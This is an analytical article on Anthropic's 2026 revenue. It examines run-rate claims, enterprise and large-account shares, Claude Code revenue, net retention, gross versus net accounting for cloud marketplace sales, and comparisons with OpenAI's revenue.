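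Another possible source is a Goldman Sachs trading note, quoted by Wallstreetcn, that put the combined run rate of the leading AI laboratories at about $100 billion in July, roughly the sum of Anthropic's $65 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion. Someone could have attributed that total to Anthropic alone, though there is no direct evidence of this.

The run rate could still reach $100 billion by the end of December. In October, Wallstreetcn projected about $89 billion based on the third-quarter trend. The run rate has since reached $81 billion, and would have to grow by about 11% a month in November and December to pass $100 billion. It would reach about $105 billion at October's pace, or about $94 billion at the average pace of August to October.

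## Who pays: enterprises, large accounts and Claude Code

Businesses bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, usually put at about 80%. The figure goes back at least to 16 October 2025, when Reuters' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025) attributed that share to more than 300,000 business and enterprise customers. Reuters did not say where the figure came from. It very probably originated with Anthropic, because Dario Amodei gave the same figure soon after Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*.

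Anthropic's run rate was approaching $7 billion at the time of the Reuters report. PitchBook was still using the 80% figure in June 2026, and its analyst Harrison Rolfes repeated it to Lauricella after the run rate had passed $65 billion. Neither cited a newer source.

### What counts as enterprise revenue

Most of Anthropic's 300,000 business customers must be small, even though the word "enterprise" suggests large corporations. Anthropic said it had fewer than 1,000 two years before it reached that number. Amodei said in a CMSWire profile that most revenue came through the API or from companies that use Claude inside their own products. The code editor Cursor was an early example. Other companies buy Claude for their staff, and Sacra reported that the consulting firm Deloitte had made it available to more than 470,000 employees.

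In August, *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, instead gave a range of 75–85% for the share of revenue that came from companies' use of the API. That wording treats business customers and API customers as the same group, but companies can also buy subscription seats for their staff, and a programmer working alone can pay for the API.

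Coverage of the S-1 made the same mistake. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, wrote that $13.1 billion of first-half revenue, or roughly 80%, came from enterprise customers paying consumption fees. The $13.1 billion is total consumption revenue from all customers, so it doesn't confirm the older figure, even though it appears to. The accounts split revenue by how customers pay and don't directly show how much comes from businesses.

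The filing's data on large accounts are better evidence. According to Sacra, in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, customers who each spent at least $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. Hardly any individual spends that much on Claude, so businesses must have supplied at least about 74%. The other 26%, about $9.2 billion, came from some 40 million smaller customers, who paid about $230 each on average. That is close to the price of a year's Pro subscription, but this group also includes small companies. If small companies supplied a quarter of the group's revenue, the total business share would be about 80%, and if they supplied two-fifths, it would be about 85%. The usual figure of 80% is therefore plausible.

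### How an agent's work becomes revenue

An agent such as Claude Code calls the model at every step of a job. Each call normally includes the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of earlier steps, so the amount of text the customer pays for grows as the job goes on.

Suppose a programmer paying API rates asks an agent to fix a bug. The first call contains 20,000 tokens of code and instructions. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, and the test results and newly opened files add another 1,500, so every call is 2,000 tokens longer than the last. After 50 steps the agent has sent 3.45 million input tokens and received 25,000 output tokens. At Opus 5.5's list prices, the input costs $13.80 and the output 50 cents.

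The table shows the cost of the same job on three models, and of a job with twice as many steps, at the list prices in Sacra's profile.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $7.15 | $24.30 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $14.30 | $48.60 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $35.75 | $121.50 |

Doubling the number of steps more than triples the bill, because the later calls are the longest. Most customers would pay much less than the full price, since about 97% of the input in the 50-step job is text that the model has already processed, and Anthropic charges less for reused input under a system called prompt caching. A 90% discount on the reused input, for instance, would cut the Opus bill from $14.30 to about $2.30. Customers who run agents on Anthropic's hosting service also pay 8 cents for each hour a session is active.

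Rolfes said this mechanism contributes to Anthropic's growth, as more customers use more agents, which take more steps and consume more tokens per task. It also makes companies' bills hard to predict, because an employer can count its programmers but doesn't know in advance how many steps their agents will take.

Efficiency improvements can reduce customers' spending. Anthropic said in its S-1 that Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The list price fell by only 20%, from Opus 5's $5 and $25 per million input and output tokens. If customers pay list prices, the rest of the saving implies that Opus 5.5 needs about 25% fewer tokens per task. A customer who switched would have to run two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before.

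Rolfes thought usage would grow fast enough to make up for falling prices. He cited July data from Vercel, whose platform offers Claude to developers. The number of tokens there rose 59% and spending rose 37%, although the average price per token fell 13.6%. Anthropic needs its customers to behave this way, but the data cover only one platform, and developers who build with AI are probably among the keenest users.

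### Large accounts

Anthropic groups its large customers by the revenue each brought in over the previous twelve months. Rijo reported that, at 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had brought in $100,000 or more, more than 1,900 had brought in above $1 million, and about 250 had brought in above $10 million. Each total includes the customers in the higher groups, so calculating the minimum they could have paid requires separating the groups first.

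| Revenue per customer over twelve months | Number of customers | Minimum revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Above $10 million | about 250 | $2.5 billion |
| $1 million to $10 million | about 1,650 | $1.65 billion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | about 10,000 | $1.0 billion |
| All large accounts | about 11,900 | $5.15 billion |

The actual $26.1 billion is five times this minimum and averages $2.2 million per large account. Much of the difference comes from the largest customers. Sacra reported that the top five generated about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion. Adding the minimum for the other large accounts brings the total to at least $13.4 billion.

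Anthropic has used different definitions of a large account, so older counts are not directly comparable. In its September 2025 funding announcement, Anthropic (2025) counted customers with over $100,000 in run-rate revenue and said their number had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. A company that began spending $40,000 a month in August 2026 would have had a run rate of $480,000 by the end of September but would have paid only $80,000, too little for the S-1 count, which is based on actual revenue. PitchBook's spring count of "1,000-plus" customers above $1 million also relied on annualized spending. The 1,900 customers counted at the end of September had each brought in over $1 million, so the number of big customers probably grew by more than the two totals suggest.

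### Net revenue retention of 900%

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. It counts customers who have left as zero and excludes new ones. Anthropic put its rate at about 900% as of 30 September. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on the German finance site Finanzen.net, explained this as existing customers paying nine times as much as a year earlier.

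Existing customers evidently drove most of Anthropic's growth, though the exact method behind the 900% rate could change their estimated share. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.382 billion. If the rate compares third quarters and covers all customers, the customers from that quarter spent about $12.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would be 73% of the quarter's revenue, with the other 27% coming from customers who had joined since.

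PitchBook had estimated a retention rate of 140% in June, with an upper bound of 170%. It called the estimate conservative and expected to revise it once the S-1 was public. A rate of 140% was far too low for Anthropic, though it would be strong for a company that sells software by the seat, where spending grows roughly with the number of employees who use it. At 140%, customers from a year earlier would have spent only $1.9 billion in the third quarter, and new customers would have had to supply nearly 90% of revenue.

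The retention rate tracks spending by an original group of customers, so it can rise even when many of them leave. Suppose ten customers each spent $1 million last year, then five left and the other five each raised their spending to $18 million. The group's spending would go from $10 million to $90 million, a retention rate of 900%, even though half the customers were gone. There is no sign that Anthropic lost customers on that scale, but the rate alone can't rule it out.

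The ninefold increase also started from a low base. In the summer of 2025 many companies were only trying Claude out, and Claude Code had been fully available for just a few months. A customer who goes from a trial with ten programmers to a company-wide rollout can easily spend nine times as much, but can do so only once. The rate will almost certainly fall sharply in the coming year, even if every customer stays. Existing customers alone would have to spend more than $150 billion in the third quarter of 2027 to match the ninefold increase.

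### What Claude Code brings in

Claude Code, Anthropic's most prominent product, made up about 18% of the company's run rate in February 2026. Anthropic announced on 12 February that Claude Code had a run rate of $2.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), when the company's total was $14 billion. Articles about the $65 billion run rate often mentioned the $2.5 billion, but the two figures are more than five months apart, so dividing one by the other, which gives just under 4%, doesn't show Claude Code's share in July.

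In June, PitchBook repeated the $2.5 billion figure for Claude Code beside a company total of $47 billion, adding only "and growing". Rolfes dated it correctly in his later interview, saying Claude Code had passed that level "back in February". Comparing each figure with the company's run rate at about the same time gives a very different result from the 4%.

| Date | Claude Code run rate | Company run rate | Share |
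|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | over $0.5 billion | over $5 billion | about 10% |
| October 2025 | nearly $1 billion | nearly $7 billion | about 14% |
| 12 February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% |

Anthropic does not appear to have published a later figure for Claude Code. If the product had kept its February share, its run rate would have been about $11.6 billion at the end of July. Its share had been rising, so the actual figure may have been higher, but that is a guess.

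Anthropic also has not published a revenue figure for coding as a whole. That figure would be larger than Claude Code's revenue because it would include what companies such as Cursor pay to run their coding tools on Claude. Rolfes said that Claude Code and enterprise customers together generated more than half of revenue, but this doesn't separate coding from other work because many Claude Code users are enterprise customers.

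The 54% that PitchBook gave for "enterprise coding" is Anthropic's share of what companies spend on AI for coding, not coding's share of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an article on the site allmind.ai, traced the figure to a November 2025 survey of 495 US business decision-makers. Menlo Ventures, the firm behind the survey, is an investor in Anthropic, and the result was seven months old when PitchBook used it.

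### How secure the revenue is

According to Herrera and Kahn, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that much of its revenue lacks long-term commitments and that customers can reduce their use or leave with limited or no notice under their contracts. The company has been offering discounted token rates to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend.

Contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet booked rose 28%, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September, while quarterly revenue grew 47%. At the end-of-October sales rate, $13.8 billion is about two months' revenue, and sales beyond that depend on customers choosing to continue.

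Losing one big customer would hurt Anthropic but would not be a disaster. None accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Azhar (2026) judged in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that concentration was "not a major issue". The trend supports his view. Sacra reported that customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the top five supplied 21%. The top five's share over the nine months was 25%, which implies about 29% in the first half, assuming they were the same five companies. Customers outside the top five spent about $13.4 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half.

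Five companies account for 21% of revenue, so each averages about 4%, or about $3.4 billion of the run rate at the end of October. Anthropic's run rate grew by roughly three times that amount in October. Growth was slower in August and September, when losing one such customer would have offset about a month's growth.

A greater danger is that many customers could switch to rivals at once. More than 80% of current revenue came from models at most six months old, according to Azhar, which shows that Anthropic's new models sell but also that its customers change models quickly. Many already have accounts with its rivals. Sacra described companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best. Mowshowitz linked the slower third quarter partly to a period when Claude compared badly with its competitors.

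Anthropic also competes with some of its own customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cited. Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor pays for every token its users consume, so it has a strong reason to move tasks to a cheaper model. These cases show that large customers can leave, but they don't show how many do, and neither comes with a dollar amount.

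PitchBook argued that Claude Code is harder to replace than it looks. Companies have built it into the automated systems that test and release their software, and into their regulatory compliance procedures. Replacing it would mean changing and rechecking all of these, which is much more work than selecting another model. PitchBook expected a lead on benchmarks to fade within six to twelve months, but thought the difficulty of switching would last. The argument is weaker for customers who use Claude through the API, since their software may need only modest changes to call another model.

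Anthropic's success in coding also makes it dependent on coding. PitchBook warned that revenue could narrow if companies' spending on coding levelled off or spread across specialized tools. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) found evidence in the S-1 that business use was broadening and that customers were moving from bare models to Anthropic's finished products. But work outside coding brings in much less per person so far. Rijo reported that Claude Enterprise users who don't code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. If all 470,000 Deloitte employees with access used Claude at that rate, the firm would pay at most about $420 million a year, or 0.5% of Anthropic's October run rate. To earn as much from office workers as from programmers, Anthropic would need a very large number of them or much heavier use by each.

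Customers may also decide they are spending too much on AI in general. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which concluded that after the companies invested in AI "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic's run rate has nevertheless risen by more than $30 billion since that article appeared in June, though complaints about cost may have made customers quicker to try cheaper models.

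Anthropic may lose some of this revenue by enforcing its own rules. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, about as much as one of its five largest customers paid over the same period.

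## Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft: gross and net counting

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, came through marketplaces run by cloud companies, which rent out computing power and software over the internet. Anthropic counts the full price customers pay there as revenue, including the cloud company's share.

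### How a marketplace sale works

Besides selling Claude directly, Anthropic offers it on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A bank that already runs its software on Amazon's cloud, AWS, can turn on Claude in Bedrock and pay for it through its AWS bill. Amazon collects the payment for Anthropic and takes a fee. According to Sacra, large companies like this arrangement because they don't have to approve a new supplier.

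Anthropic still has a direct contract with the customer, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), a Chinese account of a press report on the confidential prospectus. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and outside companies were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned that disputes or delays in these collections could hurt its cash flow.

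In 2025 the marketplaces brought in about $2.16 billion. According to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on those sales, or 16 cents per dollar.

According to the S-1, as quoted in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026), fees to channel partners rose by $341 million in 2025, which implies that they were about $10 million in 2024. Fees in the first half of 2026 were $2.7 billion higher than in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's total budget for sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025 was $120 million, so the fees a year later must have been between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion.

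| Period | Revenue | Marketplace share | Marketplace sales | Partner fees | Fees per dollar of marketplace sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | about $10 million | 8 cents |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion | $351 million | 16 cents |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $2.7–2.8 billion | about 35 cents |

The last column assumes that all the fees went to cloud companies. Some may have gone to other partners, such as consulting firms, so 35 cents is probably too high. Even if a quarter of the fees went elsewhere, the cloud companies would have received about 26 cents per dollar, well above the 2025 rate. They may have negotiated better terms. Anthropic told investors that these costs may fluctuate as a percentage of revenue, partly because of changes in its distribution agreements.

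Reports on the prospectus give only a combined share for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces. Microsoft's part in 2025 must have been small or nil, because the 47% share for that year covers only Amazon and Google. The marketplace share rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025 but hardly changed in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic's direct sales were by then growing almost as fast as its marketplace sales.

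### Principal and agent

Under US accounting rules, when two companies take part in a sale, the one that controls the service before the customer receives it is the principal and books the full price as revenue. A company that only arranges the sale is an agent and books its fee. Signs of control include setting the price and being responsible for delivering what the customer bought.

Suppose a customer buys $100 worth of Claude through a marketplace, the cloud company keeps $25, and Anthropic spends $40 on the computing needed to do the work. Anthropic's accounts for the sale would look like this under each method:

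| | Gross counting | Net counting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Cloud company's share, booked as a marketing cost | $25 | – |
| Computing | $40 | $40 |
| Profit | $35 | $35 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 35% | 47% |
| Gross margin | 60% | 47% |

Anthropic ends up with $35 either way, but gross counting makes its revenue a third larger, so its profit margin falls from 47% to 35%. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, rises from 47% to 60%, because the cloud company's $25 counts as marketing and not as a direct cost. An investor who compares Anthropic's gross margin with that of a company that counts net would therefore overrate Anthropic.

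If Anthropic is the principal, the cloud company books only its $25 fee as revenue. If the cloud company is the principal, it books $100 of revenue and a $75 cost for buying the service from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's choice

Anthropic treats itself as the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service, according to 金融界. It books the fees that cloud companies earn for selling Claude under "sales, marketing, and partnerships". Partner fees made up at least 85% of that $3.17 billion expense in the first half of 2026. The expense doesn't include the computing Anthropic buys from the cloud companies, so Haranas was only partly right when he wrote that it leaves out what Anthropic spends on them.

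The facts mostly support Anthropic's choice. It has its own contract with the customer, and its computing expenses include the cost of serving people who buy through partners, so it bears the loss if serving them costs more than expected. But the cloud company bills the customer and often had a relationship with them first.

Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can "come to a different conclusion", depending on their contracts with customers and the case they make to the SEC. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, also considered both methods permissible and expected the SEC to examine the choice closely. Letters between the SEC and Anthropic may show how strongly the SEC questioned that choice. The SEC normally publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration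 takes effect, which here means mid-December.

PitchBook correctly reported in June that Anthropic counted its cloud sales gross. It also expected the S-1 to "redefine the top-line revenue number" once Anthropic applied US accounting standards, but the revenue in the S-1 closely matched the earlier press reports.

OpenAI, which counts some of its own partner sales net, told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June report that 龙 cited. That amount is about right for 2026, when the fees passed $2.7 billion in six months, but far too high for 2025. Whether the revenue is inflated at all depends on whether Anthropic is the principal in these sales.

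### Investors, suppliers, resellers and customers

Even if the accounting is correct, the companies that resell Claude have other reasons to want Anthropic to grow. Amazon had invested $18 billion in it by the end of June 2026, EconoTimes reported, and Anthropic could still draw $15 billion from an Amazon financing facility. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036. Google is also a shareholder and a major supplier of computing, and a March agreement gave it the option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price. The S-1 also lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors.

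Both investors have profited from Anthropic's rising valuation. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake at roughly $74 billion on paper, based on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. That valuation had more than doubled by the end of May. In one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than from its advertising business, according to Rijo. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) cited a report that about half of both companies' recent AI profit gains came from marking up their Anthropic holdings.

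Critics worry that money is moving in a circle. If Amazon invests $1 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on AWS, Amazon gets the cash back as cloud revenue and keeps the shares. This raises Amazon's revenue but not Anthropic's, because money from selling shares isn't revenue. Anthropic's revenue would be circular only if its investors also bought Claude. When a bank buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the money comes from the bank rather than from Amazon.

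The cloud companies also buy Claude for their own use. The prospectus describes them as customers, 金融界 reported, but the coverage doesn't say how much they spend. The top five customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft's own purchases can't have exceeded that share in total. The real share is probably much smaller, unless all three are among the top five and the other two bought very little.

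This limit works only if Anthropic counts the bank in the example, not Amazon, as the customer in a marketplace sale. It almost certainly does. Sales through the three cloud companies were worth nearly half its revenue, so if it counted those companies as the customers, at least one would have been well above 10%, and no customer was that large.

Two customers that the prospectus did not name each supplied 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (QbitAI, 2026) cites an earlier report by The Information that some investors believed Anthropic's two largest customers were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both offer Claude alongside rival models. Microsoft, which resells Claude, owns GitHub, so if those investors were right, it was also one of Anthropic's largest customers.

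PitchBook estimated in June that "related-party revenue from Amazon and Google" might make up 15–30% of Anthropic's total, but didn't specify whether this meant sales through the two companies or their own purchases. The estimate was too low for sales through them, which had already reached 47% of the total in 2025. The top of the range was too high for their own purchases, because each company accounted for at most 10% of the total, or 20% combined.

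PitchBook also noted that gross counting can make customers look more loyal than they are. A customer who spends $100 through a marketplace two years in a row shows no decline in the gross figures. But if the cloud company's share rises from $16 to $35, the amount Anthropic keeps falls from $84 to $65. Company-wide, partner fees rose from about 8% of revenue in 2025 to about 17% in the first half of 2026. Subtracting them would lower Anthropic's net revenue retention modestly, from about 900% to roughly 810%.

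Dependence on the cloud companies is a better-supported concern than circular revenue. Anthropic presents these relationships as an advantage because the companies' sales forces reach customers it could not easily reach alone. But it also warns that the companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which may affect how much computing they allocate to it and how hard they promote Claude. Google, for example, sells Claude on the same platform as its own Gemini models. PitchBook added that if Amazon or Google pulled back after the listing, Anthropic could lose sales and the support of a major shareholder at the same time.

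The partners' influence comes mostly from the computing they supply and the customers they bring, and less from their shares. The cover of the S-1 states that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of Class N stock, which generally carries no votes, but it does not name them.

### The $65 billion on a net basis

On a net basis, the July run rate of $65 billion would have been about $54 billion to $61 billion, depending on how much of its revenue Anthropic passes on to partners.

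| Assumption | Share removed | Net run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Axios's source, low end | 6% | $61 billion |
| Partner fees as in 2025 | 7.7% | $60 billion |
| Axios's source, high end | 10% | $58.5 billion |
| Partner fees as in the first half of 2026 | about 17% | $54 billion |

All four rows assume that July's mix of direct and marketplace sales resembled the mix in the earlier period or in the business the source had in mind. The lowest figure also assumes that net counting would subtract every partner fee from revenue. Anthropic might instead record some of those fees as marketing costs, such as a payment to a consulting firm for finding a customer, which would make the net run rate somewhat higher.

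The lower half of the range is still more likely, because the 17% comes from filed accounts for the six months just before July. The 6–10% estimate from Axios's source fits the 2025 accounts better. That estimate may have been out of date or covered only the sales whose accounting was open to dispute.

PitchBook made a much larger deduction, writing that May's $47 billion run rate might be closer to $25 billion to $35 billion on a net basis and without related-party revenue. The same proportions would reduce $65 billion to between $35 billion and $48 billion. Deducting 15–30% for Amazon and Google alone would have left $33 billion to $40 billion of the $47 billion, so PitchBook must have deducted another $5 billion to $8 billion, presumably for the resellers' share.

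PitchBook's deduction is too harsh if the related-party revenue consists mainly of marketplace sales. The buyers are mostly independent companies, and Anthropic keeps most of what they pay, so removing those sales entirely would leave out real demand for Claude. The deduction makes more sense for Claude that Amazon and Google buy for themselves, but no one can calculate it unless Anthropic publishes the amount of those purchases.

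## Anthropic's revenue compared with OpenAI's in 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. That was nearly three times Anthropic's $4.585 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 70% higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from journalists who obtained what the company had told investors or staff.

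### Quarterly revenue and run rates

OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, took those figures from The Wall Street Journal and expected them to disappoint investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that revenue then rose almost 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion. OpenAI gave investors the $10 billion figure on 10 November.

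| Period | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion | OpenAI ahead by $8.5 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | OpenAI ahead by $1.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | Anthropic ahead by $4.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | Anthropic ahead by $7.0 billion |

OpenAI's run rate was $25 billion in April, according to The Indian Panorama's *AI market is ours*. It passed $40 billion in August, roughly double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* that it was close to $50 billion by the end of September, and quoted OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as saying that it had grown 70% since the end of June, which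 implies it was about $29 billion then.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | about $9 billion | about $20 billion |
| April | over $30 billion | $25 billion |
| May | over $47 billion | – |
| End of June | about $57 billion (estimate) | about $29 billion (estimate) |
| End of July (Anthropic), mid-August (OpenAI) | over $65 billion | over $40 billion |
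| End of September | about $71 billion (estimate) | about $50 billion |
| End of October | about $81 billion | – |

The June estimate for Anthropic assumes steady growth between May and July.

OpenAI's third-quarter figures are consistent with each other. A run rate that climbed steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion would produce about $9.7 billion of revenue over the three months, close to the $10 billion OpenAI reported.

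### When Anthropic moved ahead

Anthropic's announced run rate probably passed OpenAI's in late March. Anthropic's was $19 billion on 3 March and more than $30 billion on 6 April, and at a steady rate of growth it would have crossed $25 billion around 23 March. The date could be a week or two earlier or later, since nobody has published OpenAI's run rate for that month.

Whether Anthropic was ahead in early April depends on how each company counts sales through cloud partners. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, argued on 10 April that Anthropic was not ahead. When a customer bought $1 of OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI counted only the 20 cents it received. A person familiar with the numbers told him that OpenAI's run rate would rise by up to $8 billion if it counted the full price, as Anthropic does. The total would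 then be as much as $33 billion, compared with Anthropic's $30 billion.

Partner fees were about 17% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Subtracting them, as OpenAI's method does, gives Anthropic a run rate of about $25 billion in early April, level with OpenAI's. At the 2025 fee rate of about 8%, it would have been nearly $28 billion. Converting OpenAI's figure to Anthropic's method gives a different comparison because OpenAI kept a much smaller share of its partner sales than Anthropic did, so counting those sales at full price raises OpenAI's figure more.

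By mid-May, Anthropic's run rate was higher than OpenAI's under either accounting method. After partner fees, Anthropic's $47 billion run rate was about $39 billion, and OpenAI's was very unlikely to have been above the $29 billion it reached at the end of June. Adding the full $8 billion to OpenAI's figure gives $37 billion, still below Anthropic's $47 billion. On a common basis, Anthropic therefore took the lead at some point between early April and mid-May.

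Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which cited the Journal. Anthropic's figure later appeared in its filed accounts, but OpenAI's still comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI's $6.7 billion figure would have to be too low by nearly $5 billion to reverse the order. Deducting 17% for partner fees still leaves Anthropic well ahead, with $9.6 billion for the quarter.

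Some coverage understated how abrupt the change was. Wheatley wrote that Anthropic's revenue had risen by "more than 50%" from the first quarter to the second, but it had risen by 144%.

### OpenAI's criticism and Anthropic's answer

Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in a memo to staff on 12 April that Anthropic used "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is" and that this overstated its $30 billion run rate by roughly $8 billion, The Indian Panorama reported. Removing that amount would leave $22 billion, less than OpenAI's $25 billion. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no immediate comment.

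Dresser said Anthropic should subtract $8 billion, the same amount Albergotti had said OpenAI would add by counting the full price. Anthropic's accounts don't support Dresser's claim. If about 48% of Anthropic's sales went through marketplaces, as in the first half of the year, then $30 billion of run rate included about $14.4 billion of marketplace sales. Cloud companies would have had to keep 56 cents of each dollar of those sales for the overstatement to reach $8 billion, but the filed fees imply they kept at most about 35 cents.

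Albergotti's version is at least arithmetically plausible. If OpenAI received 20 cents of each dollar and the remaining 80 cents came to $8 billion, customers were spending $10 billion a year through OpenAI's partners, and OpenAI was booking $2 billion of that, or 8% of its run rate.

Anthropic answered in its prospectus by arguing that it should be treated as the principal in these sales. Axios reported in September that OpenAI "sees net revenue as more accurate".

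Dresser also claimed that OpenAI's own figures were closer to what regulators would require of a public company. But the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither company was reporting "on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit" (one by any of the four largest accounting firms). Anthropic's later accounts weaken his criticism, since they still count partner sales at the full price. His criticism is fair for run rates, though, because accounting standards don't define them.

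OpenAI's August run rate included revenue it used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a person with knowledge of the figure told The Information. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April, when the two companies changed their agreement, according to Dina. Steady growth from June to September would put OpenAI's run rate at about $38 billion in mid-August, so the old Azure revenue may have added about $2 billion. Albergotti's figures also imply $2 billion, though both estimates are rough.

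### The August gap on a common basis

Different annualizing methods explain very little of the $25 billion gap between the August run rates. Axios cited a report by The Information that both companies annualize recent sales in roughly similar ways. OpenAI has not published its formula, but the effect of any difference is likely small. For example, multiplying July's sales by 12 gives a result about 2% higher than multiplying 28 days of sales by 13, because it covers the equivalent of 372 days instead of 364.

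Partner sales make a bigger difference. The table compares the two companies on the same basis in several ways, using Anthropic's run rate at the end of July and OpenAI's in mid-August.

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $65 billion | $40 billion | $25 billion |
| Net, removing 6–10% from Anthropic (Axios's source) | $58.5–61 billion | $40 billion | about $19–21 billion |
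| Net, removing 17% from Anthropic (first-half accounts) | $54 billion | $40 billion | $14 billion |
| Gross, adding April's $8 billion to OpenAI | $65 billion | $48 billion | $17 billion |

Anthropic leads by at least $14 billion under every method. Removing the old Azure revenue from OpenAI's figure would widen the lead slightly on a net basis. For the two companies to be equal at $40 billion, Anthropic would have had to give partners 38% of its revenue. Since 48% of its sales go through marketplaces, that would be about 80 cents of every marketplace dollar.

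The gross row is the least certain, because the $8 billion dates from April and OpenAI's partner sales have changed since then. OpenAI lost its share of the Azure sales but began selling through Amazon Web Services, where Dresser described demand as "frankly staggering" in the memo. According to Axios, OpenAI counts only its own share of "certain" partner sales, so it may count others at the full price.

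### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and was nearing $70 billion, which suggested that OpenAI had almost caught up with Anthropic. On 8 October, the Financial Times put OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion instead.

There are two explanations for the $20 billion difference between reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the higher figure to an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a direct comparison. Dina cited The Information's source, who traced the figure to one investor's estimate, made after Friar said the run rate had grown 70% in the quarter.

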